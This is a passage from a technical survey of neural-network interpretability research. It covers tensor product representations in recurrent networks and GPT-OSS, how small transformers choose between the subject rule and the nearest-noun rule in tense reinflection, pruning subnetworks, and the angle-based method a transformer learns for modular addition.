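| *shaberu* type | 37 | +1.00 | +2.02 |
| all irregular verbs | 157 | +0.97 | +1.22 |
| *iku* (go) only | 1 | +0.76 | +1.01 |
| *shaberu* type and *iku* | 38 | +0.49 | +1.00 |

Removing the same types from both sets makes the test easier because it takes out the hardest verbs, although Zhang argues that it rules out an effect of the test's composition. An earlier version of the study, *When Irregularity Helps* (Zhang, 2026), lists the errors made before any verbs were removed. The *shaberu* type accounted for two of the first transformer's eight errors and three of the second's nine. With about 396 verbs in the test, deleting this type would raise accuracy by about 0.5 points for the first transformer and 0.7 for the second, without retraining. The rest of the gain amounts to about two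 test verbs for the first transformer and five for the second.

Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Zhang acknowledges running each ablation only once, and accuracy on the full data had standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.82 points across five runs. Dropping *iku*, a verb that neither transformer ever got wrong, appeared to add 0.76 and 1.01 points. Dropping it along with the *shaberu* type appeared to halve the benefit of removing that type. One verb in almost 4,000 is unlikely to have such large and contradictory effects on how the others are learned, so most of this is probably variation between runs. The gain of 2.02 points is more suggestive than the gain of 1.00, but it also comes from a single run.

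The causal claim is therefore unproven. Testing it would require many runs with and without the *shaberu* type, all scored on the same remaining verbs, and control runs that leave out 37 other verbs chosen at random.

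## Finding roles and fillers in a network's vectors

In an encoder-decoder without attention, a single vector has to encode both the sounds in a word and their order. If the encoder only added up one vector per sound, "slit" and "silt" would get the same vector. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed the *tensor product representation*, a way to encode structures such as ordered sounds in a vector, as a design for networks that handle symbols. Since 2018, he and others have tested whether ordinary networks learn it through training.

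### Multiplying fillers by roles

A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, which are its elements, in *roles*, which are the positions they occupy. In "slit", the filler s has the role "first sound". Each filler and each role has a vector of its own. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a small table of numbers, the *tensor product* (written ⊗). The encoding of the structure is the sum of these tables:

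encoding = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

As an invented example, let the letters be A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 3), and let the roles be first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1).

| | A ⊗ first | B ⊗ second | Sum: A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 | 4, 2 |

The left-hand numbers in the last two columns, 3 and 4, are A + B, so they are the same in both orders. The right-hand numbers are A − B in one order and B − A in the other, which distinguishes the two sequences.

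To recover the first letter, one needs a vector that gives 1 when multiplied with the role "first" and 0 when multiplied with "second". Here that vector is (½, ½). Applied to "A then B", it gives:

top row: 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2

bottom row: 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1

The result, (2, 1), is A. The same calculation on "B then A" gives (1, 3), which is B. This step, called *unbinding*, works for any letter in first position, so the role behaves like a variable. The filler behaves like a symbol because its vector is the same in every role. Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that exact unbinding is always possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If both roles had the same vector, the encoding would contain the letters but not their order.

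### Fitting the formula to a trained network

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues looked for this structure in recurrent networks in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). They trained encoder-decoders on sequences of one to six digits. The encoder turned each sequence into 60 numbers. They analysed these encodings with a *Tensor Product Decomposition Network*, which is the formula above with adjustable vectors.

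The researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a guess about which positions the network distinguishes. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear transformation to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the real encodings. The transformation turns the table into a list of the right length and can stretch or rotate it. Without this transformation, no fit on a network that reversed sequences scored above 0.1%.

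Finally, the researchers feed the formula's output to the network's decoder without retraining it. The *substitution accuracy* is the share of test sequences for which the decoder still gives the right answer. The table shows averages over five networks for each task. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

| Role scheme | Role of the 6 in 3116 | Copying | Reversing | Interleaving | Sorting |
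|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | fourth | 87.1% | 6.2% | 26.9% | 89.5% |
| Right to left | last | 11.2% | 98.6% | 18.1% | 89.5% |
| Both directions | fourth and last | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| Neighbours | between 1 and the end | 27.9% | 17.7% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Tree position | right branch of a right branch | 24.6% | 20.4% | 35.7% | 89.0% |
| Bag of words | same as every other digit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 89.2% |

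The best roles depend on the task. A network that copies a sequence mostly encodes positions from the left, one that reverses it encodes them from the right, and one that interleaves needs both. Sorting doesn't depend on input order, and a single role for all digits works almost as well for it as any other scheme, so the network had apparently lost most of the order information. The neighbour scheme, which resembles the overlapping triples of the 1986 past-tense network, fits poorly wherever order matters.

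The decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did. With a left-to-right encoder and a decoder that writes along the branches of a tree, tree positions gave 88.1% on copying and left-to-right positions gave only 5.3%. The method failed on a copying network that read and wrote in both directions at once, where no scheme exceeded 17.9%. That network copied only 83.4% of sequences correctly, so it may have had no reliable way of storing order, or it may have used roles that nobody tried.

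The results were weaker for four existing networks that encode English sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the sentence vectors and counted how often a classifier gave the same answer for a vector and its approximation. For the SPINN network, agreement on three tasks averaged 73% to 76% with ordered roles and 74% with a bag of words. On a fourth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, agreement was 76% with tree positions and 58% with a bag of words. No scheme fitted another network, Skip-thought, well on that task. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks learned little about word order because their training, like training on sorting, rarely required it.

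### ROLE and the SCAN commands

Hand-made schemes work only if someone can guess the roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) instead used a second network, ROLE, to learn them. ROLE reads the input and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors, and a penalty during training pushes each mixture towards a single role. Apart from this penalty, ROLE is trained only to make the sum of the bound word and role vectors match the encoding of the network under study.

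They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. SCAN pairs 20,910 artificial commands with the action sequences they stand for. For example, the correct output for "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" is to turn right twice and jump, doing this three times in total, and then to turn left and run, doing this twice. Fixed rules determine the correct output for every command. The network got 98.47% of its test commands right.

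Substitution accuracy was 94.83% with the roles that ROLE learned, 44.00% with the neighbour scheme, and at most 10.72% with any other hand-made scheme. ROLE gave each word a mixture of roles, whereas a symbolic structure would give each word one role. When Soulos and colleagues kept only the strongest role for each word, accuracy fell to 81.71%, but it rose to 92.44% after they refitted the vectors to these single roles, so the mixtures were mostly unnecessary.

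Two findings suggest that the structure did not come from ROLE, although ROLE is itself a network flexible enough to have supplied it. ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, and Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 conditions by hand that predict all its choices for 98.7% of the commands, which contain 151,688 words in total.

Some of these roles have a clear use. Role 30 belongs only to the word "and". Role 17 occurs only in commands with "after", which reverses the order of the two parts, but the word with this role is not always "after". In the command above, it is "opposite". In such commands, role 46 marks the last word, where "twice" or "thrice" would be. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the decoder could check for role 17 to find out how the command is built, and then for role 46 to see how often to repeat an action. They did not test whether it does.

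A linguist would more likely have proposed roles such as "direction" and "number of repetitions". If the decoder uses the roles that ROLE found, the network is closer to what Pinker and Prince called revision than to an implementation of the familiar grammar.

The researchers also edited the encodings. In the example command, "run" has role 11, so replacing it with "look" means subtracting one product and adding another, where W is the final linear transformation:

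new encoding = old encoding − W(run ⊗ role 11) + W(look ⊗ role 11)

The decoder then ended its output with "turn left, look" twice instead of "turn left, run" twice. Further edits to the same encoding turned "jump" into "walk", "left" into "right" and "twice" into "thrice", and each changed the output as predicted. Accuracy remained high over long chains of edits. However, Soulos and colleagues only swapped words of the same grammatical category, and never replaced "and" or "after". The edits therefore mainly tested whether the decoder responds to a new filler rather than a new role.

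### Language models

Transformers are harder to analyse in this way because they spread a sentence over many vectors, one per token in each layer. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, began with small networks of four designs, including two kinds of transformer, trained to copy, reverse and interleave letters. Roles based on position counted from both ends fitted all twelve combinations of design and task, with average substitution accuracies of at least 97.3%. The neighbour scheme did worse every time despite having 729 roles to the other's 21, so the better fit was not due to having more adjustable numbers.

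They then studied the vectors that seven language models produce for the full stop at the end of a sentence. A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, made no errors on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Formulas with roles for subject, verb and object worked equally well.

For more complex sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's approximation than with the original vector. In tests on the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the sentences from the approximation and 71% from the original. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model stores a noisy version of the structure, which the formula cleans up. But the formula receives the words and their positions directly, so it can give the decoder clearer information than the model had stored. High substitution accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much of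 a vector the formula describes. Zhang and McCoy fitted similar formulas to short sentences and explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three models built to encode sentences, but only "over 60%" for three language models.

Zhang and McCoy also used unbinding to calculate probes for the subject, verb and object directly from the fitted formulas. These probes did about as well as trained ones. A successful probe and a good fit may therefore reflect the same structure rather than provide independent evidence for it.

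A decoder trained by researchers can't show what the language model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks and had it produce the answers from approximated vectors. One task was to put sentences such as "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective" into the present tense. The model must find each verb's subject to choose the right form, such as "recognizes" rather than "recognize".

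In the most successful role scheme, each word's vector holds that word and all the earlier ones. The role of an earlier word combines its own grammatical position with that of the current word. When these vectors replaced the model's own, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. However, the researchers' program supplied the grammatical positions, and the formula supplied the sentence's vectors at every layer. The experiment therefore bypassed GPT-OSS's usual analysis of the sentence and tested only whether the model can produce an answer from the result of that analysis.

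### Combinations left out of the fit

The formula can also fit well when a network has no reusable fillers and roles. An encoding might contain one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues built such a network, with a random vector for every combination of letter and position, and the formula fitted it well. This can happen because, if the filler and role vectors are long enough, the final linear transformation can give each combination any vector. The 2018 study used 20 numbers per vector for ten digits and, in the simplest schemes, six positions, so its results did not rule out an encoding with unrelated vectors.

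In 2026 the researchers therefore left certain combinations out of the fitting, such as the letter C in third position, and tested the formula on sequences that contained them. It failed completely on the network with random vectors. On almost all the trained networks, it did much better than placing the unfamiliar items at random. In validation tests on GPT-OSS with two withheld combinations per example, accuracy was 100% for the tense task but 43% for arithmetic, where random placement would give 50%. Except in arithmetic, the model's encodings seem to combine the same filler vectors with the same role vectors.

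The language model had already seen the combinations withheld from the formula, so this was not a wug test of the model. Networks can encode familiar combinations systematically and still handle new ones badly. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the encodings only for combinations that occur in the data.

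### From encoding to processing

The 2018 title says that recurrent networks "implicitly implement" tensor product representations. This is well supported for the encodings of networks that copy or reverse digits. But to implement a symbolic procedure, a network would also need later steps that find the filler of a role and treat it the same way whatever it is. Substituting the formula's vectors for the encodings cannot establish that the network has such steps, because it shows only that the decoder accepts those vectors.

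If the formula fits two commands well, subtracting "run" and adding "look" must produce a vector close to the normal encoding of the command with "look". The decoder can already handle that encoding, so a correct output is little evidence of how it does so. The edit does test whether the decoder relies on what the formula leaves out. An edited vector keeps everything in the original that the formula failed to describe, including any further trace of "run". Since the output follows the edit, the decoder must depend mainly on the part that the formula describes.

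The edits to GPT-OSS were more demanding because some changed roles. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. In the tense task, the researchers moved relative clauses from the object to the subject, which also required a verb to change from singular to plural. These edits succeeded 95.8% of the time, so the edited position affected verb agreement as well as word order.

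They also checked whether such edits merely shift a word along the sentence. Compare two sentences in which "popular" is the fifth word:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" in front of "librarian" makes it the eighth word in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. In the tense task, edits of this type worked every time on the sentence they were made for and never on the other one. With relative clauses, edits made for one sentence sometimes worked on the other. In one comparison, the matching edits worked 98% and 100% of the time, and the mismatched ones 39% and 61%. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical position, but in some sentences word order seems to matter too.

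Researchers can't tell from these edits how the later steps work. The small network that learned the rule of 78 copies each digit through a separate weight, yet changing its first input digit changes its output as a rule with a variable would predict. A decoder with separate machinery for every combination of word and role could also pass the editing tests. To rule this out, researchers would have to find states inside the decoder that match the steps of a symbolic procedure, as causal abstraction requires. McCoy and colleagues leave how networks process the structure to future work.

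They also reject the view that networks fully implement symbol systems. They favour *limitivism*, Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but implement them only approximately. One of their reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS did not always work. But an edit can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the vectors imperfectly, so the 90.3% depends on the quality of their analysis as well as on how symbolic the model is.

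## Changing the tense of a whole sentence

GPT-OSS could put a sentence into the present tense using an encoding of the sentence's grammatical structure, but it had already learned English from a great deal of text. Other researchers have trained small networks from scratch on the same task, called *tense reinflection*, to find out which rule a network adopts when its training data fit more than one.

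### Two rules that fit the same sentences

English past-tense verbs don't show whether the subject is singular or plural. "Swam" is correct for one zebra or several, but in the present tense the network has to produce either "swims" or "swim". Under the *subject rule*, a verb agrees with its grammatical subject. Under the *nearest-noun rule*, it agrees with the last noun before it. The table also includes a *first-noun rule*, where every verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence.

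| Sentence | Verb | Subject rule | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my zebra by the yak swam | swam | swims | swims | swims |
| my zebra by the yaks swam | swam | swims | swim | swims |
| my unicorn that our xylophones comforted swam | comforted | comfort | comfort | comforts |
| | swam | swims | swim | swims |

During training, the network changes tense only in sentences like the one in the top row, where all the nouns have the same number. The test sentences mix singular and plural nouns, so the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule give different answers. But the usual score counts only the main verb, which is "swam" in all three sentences. In this dataset, the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so the first-noun rule and the subject rule can give different answers only for embedded verbs such as "comforted". A network that used the first-noun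 rule would therefore get a perfect score for following the subject rule.

### Early results

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained encoder-decoders on this task in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, using 100 random starting points for each design. Nine designs read the sentence word by word, each using one of three kinds of recurrent network with one of two kinds of attention or none. Another, the ON-LSTM, also reads word by word, but constraints on its memory bias it towards grouping words into phrases.

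They compared these with a network whose connections follow the sentence's syntax tree. Its encoder combines "the" with "yaks", then adds "by", and so on, until it has one vector for the whole sentence. Its decoder splits that vector in the same way to produce the output. The researchers supply the correct tree for the encoder and the decoder.

| Network | Main verbs that follow the subject rule (median) |
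|---|---|
| Eight word-by-word designs | 0% to 4% |
| ON-LSTM | 5% |
| Tree-shaped, correct trees | 94% |
| Tree-shaped, same branching pattern for every sentence | 7% |
| Word by word, with brackets marking the correct tree | 0% |

The ninth word-by-word design failed to learn even the training task. The other designs nearly always produced the right verb, though not always in the right form, so a low score means they followed the nearest-noun rule. The last two rows show that neither a tree shape nor information about the correct tree was enough alone.

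These results show which rule the networks preferred, not which rules they could learn. When McCoy and colleagues used training data that fitted only one rule, the tree-shaped network learned the nearest-noun rule with 99% accuracy, and a word-by-word network learned the subject rule with 91% accuracy.

They also trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the correct *hierarchical* rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A *linear* rule, based only on word order, moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Scores for the hierarchical rule sometimes varied widely among networks of the same design. For one design, they ranged from 17% to 90%, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

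*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers also tended strongly toward linear rules, and concluded that their success on grammar tests came mainly from large training sets. Later experiments with different training made this conclusion doubtful.

### Longer training and a different objective

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers for 300,000 steps, long after the models had mastered sentences like those in training. The average score for the subject rule was under 50% when accuracy on such sentences levelled off, the point at which earlier researchers had stopped training, but it rose to nearly 80% by the end. Networks that learn arithmetic can show a similar delay, known as *grokking*.

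Depth also affected the result. Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each of five depths, from two to ten layers. Most networks of intermediate depth eventually scored over 80%, but very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. Earlier studies used transformers with either one to three layers or twelve, which may help explain their low scores.

Murty and colleagues had also trained their networks as language models, whereas earlier researchers had used encoder-decoders. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether this mattered. A language model learns to predict every word of the original sentence and of its transformed version. An encoder-decoder is trained to predict only the transformed version:

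language-model error = error on the input words + error on the output words

encoder-decoder error = error on the output words

One study compared five training objectives on five tasks, training five networks for each combination. Only the language-model objective consistently gave high scores for the hierarchical rule. It averaged 76% on English questions, while the other objectives never averaged above 60%, even when the size of the networks was changed. Longer training alone was therefore not enough on that task.

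On tense reinflection, however, encoder-decoders scored about as well as the language models, which averaged roughly 75%. Ahuja and colleagues suspected the encoder-decoders were using the first-noun rule. A probe on the final layer identified categories such as "singular noun" with 99% accuracy in the language model but 50% in the encoder-decoder. The encoder-decoder's score on a measure of tree-like computation also remained low.

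This is evidence that the two networks work differently, but it doesn't single out the first-noun rule. Both rules depend on whether a noun is singular or plural, so the failed probe is no stronger evidence against the subject rule than against the first-noun rule. The encoder-decoder may have used that information before the final layer. Scoring the embedded verbs would have been a more direct test.

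Ahuja and colleagues did score every verb in a simpler experiment, which trained language models only on present-tense sentences. The first-noun rule would get all the verbs right in 33% of the test sentences, and the models did substantially better.

### How the training data favour a rule

The same simpler experiment suggests why a language model might prefer the subject rule. Ahuja and colleagues wrote a hierarchical grammar and a linear grammar that could both generate the training sentences. They scored each grammar by its simplicity and by how well it predicted the data. In logarithms, the two scores add up, and a total closer to zero is better:

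hierarchical grammar: −367 − 639 = −1006

linear grammar: −619 − 616 = −1235

The hierarchical grammar predicts the data slightly less well but is much simpler, because it can reuse one description of a phrase wherever the phrase occurs. These figures are for training data with 120 types of sentence. With only 12 types, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other had the best total. Transformers trained on the 120 types scored nearly 100% on main verbs, and those trained on the 12 types scored about 50%, showing no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues call this link between the grammars' totals and the transformers' scores a correlation and do not claim that the networks contain such grammars.

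In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the mix of sentences in the tense data. In some sentences, a phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinets are here". In others, a clause does, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". They trained 50 networks on each mix, keeping the number of examples constant.

When only 5% of the sentences had such a clause, most networks did worse than chance on test sentences with a phrase, and about as well as chance on those with a clause. As this share rose towards 50%, most networks followed the subject rule on both. None of the training sentences ruled out the nearest-noun rule, so their effect on which rule the networks learned was only indirect.

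Averages can be misleading here, because a score of 75% could come from one network that follows the subject rule in three quarters of sentences, or from four networks of which three always follow it. Qin and colleagues therefore tracked each network separately, testing it every 2,000 steps:

instability = average size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next

A network that alternated between 20% and 80% would have an instability of 0.6. On the question task, every stable network ended at either 0% or 100%, while unstable ones could end in between. The pattern for tense was similar. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which used 80 random starting points per setting on the question task, also describes two clusters of scores.

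A network can also become stable without learning either rule. On the question task, this happened when the sentences that networks were trained to copy had fewer than five different grammatical structures. In one experiment, these networks applied the hierarchical rule to structures like those they had copied and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

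These datasets were designed to leave the choice open, but ordinary text contains sentences that settle it. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes a data ablation that removes such sentences from a training corpus, along with deeply nested sentences that might be indirect evidence for the subject rule.

The network's design still affects which rule it follows. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave transformers a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A network could store a subject, process the phrase after it, and then retrieve the subject for its verb. In a version of the tense task that used "do" and "does", ordinary transformers followed the subject rule 14.5% of the time and the nearest-noun rule 85.4%. Transformers with the most effective stack followed the subject rule 47.6% of the time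 and the nearest-noun rule 52.3%, but with a second stack of the same kind, they followed the subject rule only 16.7% of the time.

The low score for ordinary transformers doesn't contradict the results of Murty and colleagues, because DuSell and Cotterell stopped training soon after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off.

### Measuring how tree-like a network is

The subject rule depends on grouping words into phrases, so researchers have looked for such groups inside transformers. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that a network working strictly along a tree would build each phrase's vector only from the words in that phrase.

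To measure this, they calculate two vectors for every sequence of neighbouring words in a sentence. One comes from running the network normally. For the other, they stop the attention heads from copying in information from outside the sequence, in some cases only after the first few layers. The distance between the two vectors shows how much the sequence depends on its surroundings. A program then looks for the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance and compares it with random trees:

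tree score = average total for random trees − total for the best tree found

Suppose that "amused my zebra" occurs in a longer sentence, and that the distance is 0.1 for "my zebra" and 0.5 for "amused my". The better tree therefore groups "my" with "zebra". The two possible trees differ only in this grouping, so the score is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, minus 0.1, which is 0.2. A network that ignored all context would have a distance of zero for every sequence, so no tree would fit better than any other and its score would also be zero.

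In the 2023 experiments, Murty and colleagues found that this score was highest at the depth where networks were most likely to adopt the hierarchical rule. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention on a few words did not identify that depth. But the trees were close to the correct syntax even in networks that failed the test. A network can therefore group words correctly and still match the verb to the nearest noun. The score measures how the network encodes phrases and does not show which noun determines the verb.

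### Subnetworks that follow different rules

Ahuja and colleagues looked for the rules more directly by *pruning*, a form of ablation that removes many parts at once. They gave each attention head a gate, a number that multiplies the head's output. They then kept the network's weights fixed and trained only the gates:

gate error = error on chosen examples + penalty for each open gate

By the end, each gate is fully open or fully closed. The heads with open gates and the parts without gates form a *subnetwork* that keeps the original weights. The tense networks have four layers of eight heads, so pruning can remove any of 32 heads.

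The examples used for pruning determine which kind of subnetwork it targets. To find one that follows the subject rule, Ahuja and colleagues used 1% of the test sentences, paired with their correct answers. To find one that follows the nearest-noun rule, they changed the main verb in such sentences to agree with the nearest noun.

The most detailed results are for the question task. After 15,000 training steps, one network followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test sentences. Pruning it revealed one subnetwork that followed the rule on 100% of them, and another that never followed it but handled the ordinary sentences perfectly. A subnetwork for the linear rule first became detectable after about 6,000 steps, and one for the hierarchical rule after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both could still be found at the end of training, and the results for tense were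 consistent with this.

However, pruning can create abilities as well as find them. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), removing selected weights from an untrained network raised its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from about 10% to nearly 40%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports subnetworks of random networks that perform as well as a full network. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a large enough random transformer can almost certainly be made to approximate any given smaller one by removing individual weights.

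Choosing among 32 or 48 whole heads offers far less freedom than choosing among millions of weights. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) similarly defends pruning by arguing that the selection itself can learn little of the task. Ahuja and colleagues also checked this on the question task, where pruning failed on networks with random weights. After they added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, pruning also failed to find a linear subnetwork, even when they tried 128 combinations of settings. The subnetworks therefore depend on what the network learned in training.

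But these checks don't show that the full network uses two separate rules. In an invented example, three heads contribute to the choice of verb. Head 1 adds 2 if the subject is singular and subtracts 2 if it is plural. Heads 2 and 3 each add or subtract 1.5 in the same way, depending on the nearest noun. A positive total gives "swims" and a negative one gives "swim".

| Heads kept | my zebra by the yak | my zebra by the yaks |
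|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5, swims | 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, swim |
| 1 and 2 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, swims | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, swims |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, swims | −1.5 − 1.5 = −3, swim |

The full network always follows the nearest-noun rule. Closing the gate of head 3 leaves a subnetwork that always follows the subject rule. The subnetworks for the two rules share head 2, so they are not separate, competing mechanisms.

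Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found this kind of overlap in BERT, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They pruned the model repeatedly from different random starting points. The subnetworks that kept half of its parts had almost the same accuracy on ordinary examples, but ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one type of harder example. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed all the harder tests. Four of the nine mainly linked words that occurred in both sentences, a useful but unreliable shortcut. Yet removing the shared heads from the full model made it worse on the harder examples, so the more general behaviour apparently builds on the shortcut.

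The difference from the tense networks may partly be due to the method. Bhaskar and colleagues chose parts that reproduced the full model's predictions, while Ahuja and colleagues chose heads that produced a particular rule's answers, whether or not the full network gave those answers. Ahuja and colleagues' method is better for finding what a network could do with some heads missing than for finding what it normally does.

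Networks can also generalise without separable heads. When Ahuja and colleagues trained networks with one head per layer on the question task, on average pruning found neither subnetwork. These networks still followed the hierarchical rule about 70% of the time, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer.

Asking which rule a network learned can therefore mean asking which rule its outputs follow or which rules its parts could support. For the invented three-head network, these two questions have different answers. Patching could show which noun determines the verb without removing any heads. For example, a researcher could run the network on "my zebra by the yaks" and replace the activations for "zebra" with those for "zebras". In the invented network, the total would fall from −1 to −5 and the verb would still be "swim", whereas in a network that follows the subject rule,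 the verb would change from "swims" to "swim".

The first-noun rule predicts the same change, so the researcher would also need a sentence with an embedded verb. In "my unicorn that our xylophones comforted swam", making "unicorn" plural should change the main verb from "swims" to "swim". If it also changes the embedded verb from "comforts" to "comfort", the network is using the first-noun rule.

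## Networks that learn modular addition

The training sentences in the tense experiments fitted more than one rule, but in modular addition every input has a single correct answer. A small network can learn to give that answer almost without error. Researchers have disputed how it computes the answer.

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock, where p is 12, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. For numbers below p, a programmer would simply add them and subtract p if the total is p or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer had learned a different method, based on angles.

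Their transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units in its feed-forward layer. It reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This is grokking, which also occurred in the tense task. It happened only with *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, or a similar constraint. With enough training pairs, the network's accuracy on both sets rose at about the same time.

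### Adding by turning around a circle

The network converts each number into angles at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = k × 360°/p. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines the two numbers in the way these identities describe:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

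sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by adding up one term for each frequency, and chooses the highest score:

score of c = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the correct remainder.

Suppose p is 5 and the network has to add 3 and 4. At frequency 1, each step is 72°, so the numbers have angles of 216° and 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle of 2.

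| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to find the correct answer, but a second widens its lead over the wrong answers, because those that score high at one frequency score low at the other. With p = 113, the best wrong answer at a single frequency would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

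No step in this method produces the 7 that the programmer's version would compute before subtracting 5. The network follows the same rule as that program, but by Pinker and Prince's standard it does not implement the program, because it lacks this intermediate state. It also has to learn each number's angle separately. A number that never appeared in training would have no useful angle, so the network can generalise to new pairs but not to new numbers.

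### Evidence for the angles

Nanda and colleagues used *Fourier analysis*, which splits a pattern into regular waves. An irregular pattern over the 113 numbers would need all 56 possible frequencies. The network's vectors for the numbers had substantial strength at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single-frequency formula explained over 85% of the variation in activation.

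The network's output depends mainly on the hidden activations along ten directions, two for each key frequency. The cosine and sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variation in activations along these directions. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the computation. In the table, a lower error means that the network gave the correct answer a higher probability.

| Change | Error |
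|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the output scores with the cosine formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep the hidden activations only along the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden activations | 5.27 |

Giving every answer an equal probability would produce an error of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the output scores also raised the error considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

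The same ablations helped explain the delay in learning. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues calculated the error with only the key frequencies kept, and the error on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network learned the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it depended on them more and more, although its error on new pairs hardly changed. That error dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

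The general method had therefore been forming long before it showed in the test scores. However, these measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages, in which weight decay removes unused frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training leads to waves at all, using the statistics of the training data.

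### The clock and the pizza

The ablations show that the hidden layer contains the cosine and sine of the summed angle, but not how the network calculated them. The identities require multiplying values from one number by values from the other. Attention can do this because a head multiplies each vector it copies by a weight that depends on the input.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention always gave the two numbers equal weight. Before its feed-forward layer, the second network could only add the two numbers' vectors. It still learned addition modulo 59, apparently by an algorithm the researchers call the *pizza* rather than by adding angles, which they call the *clock*.

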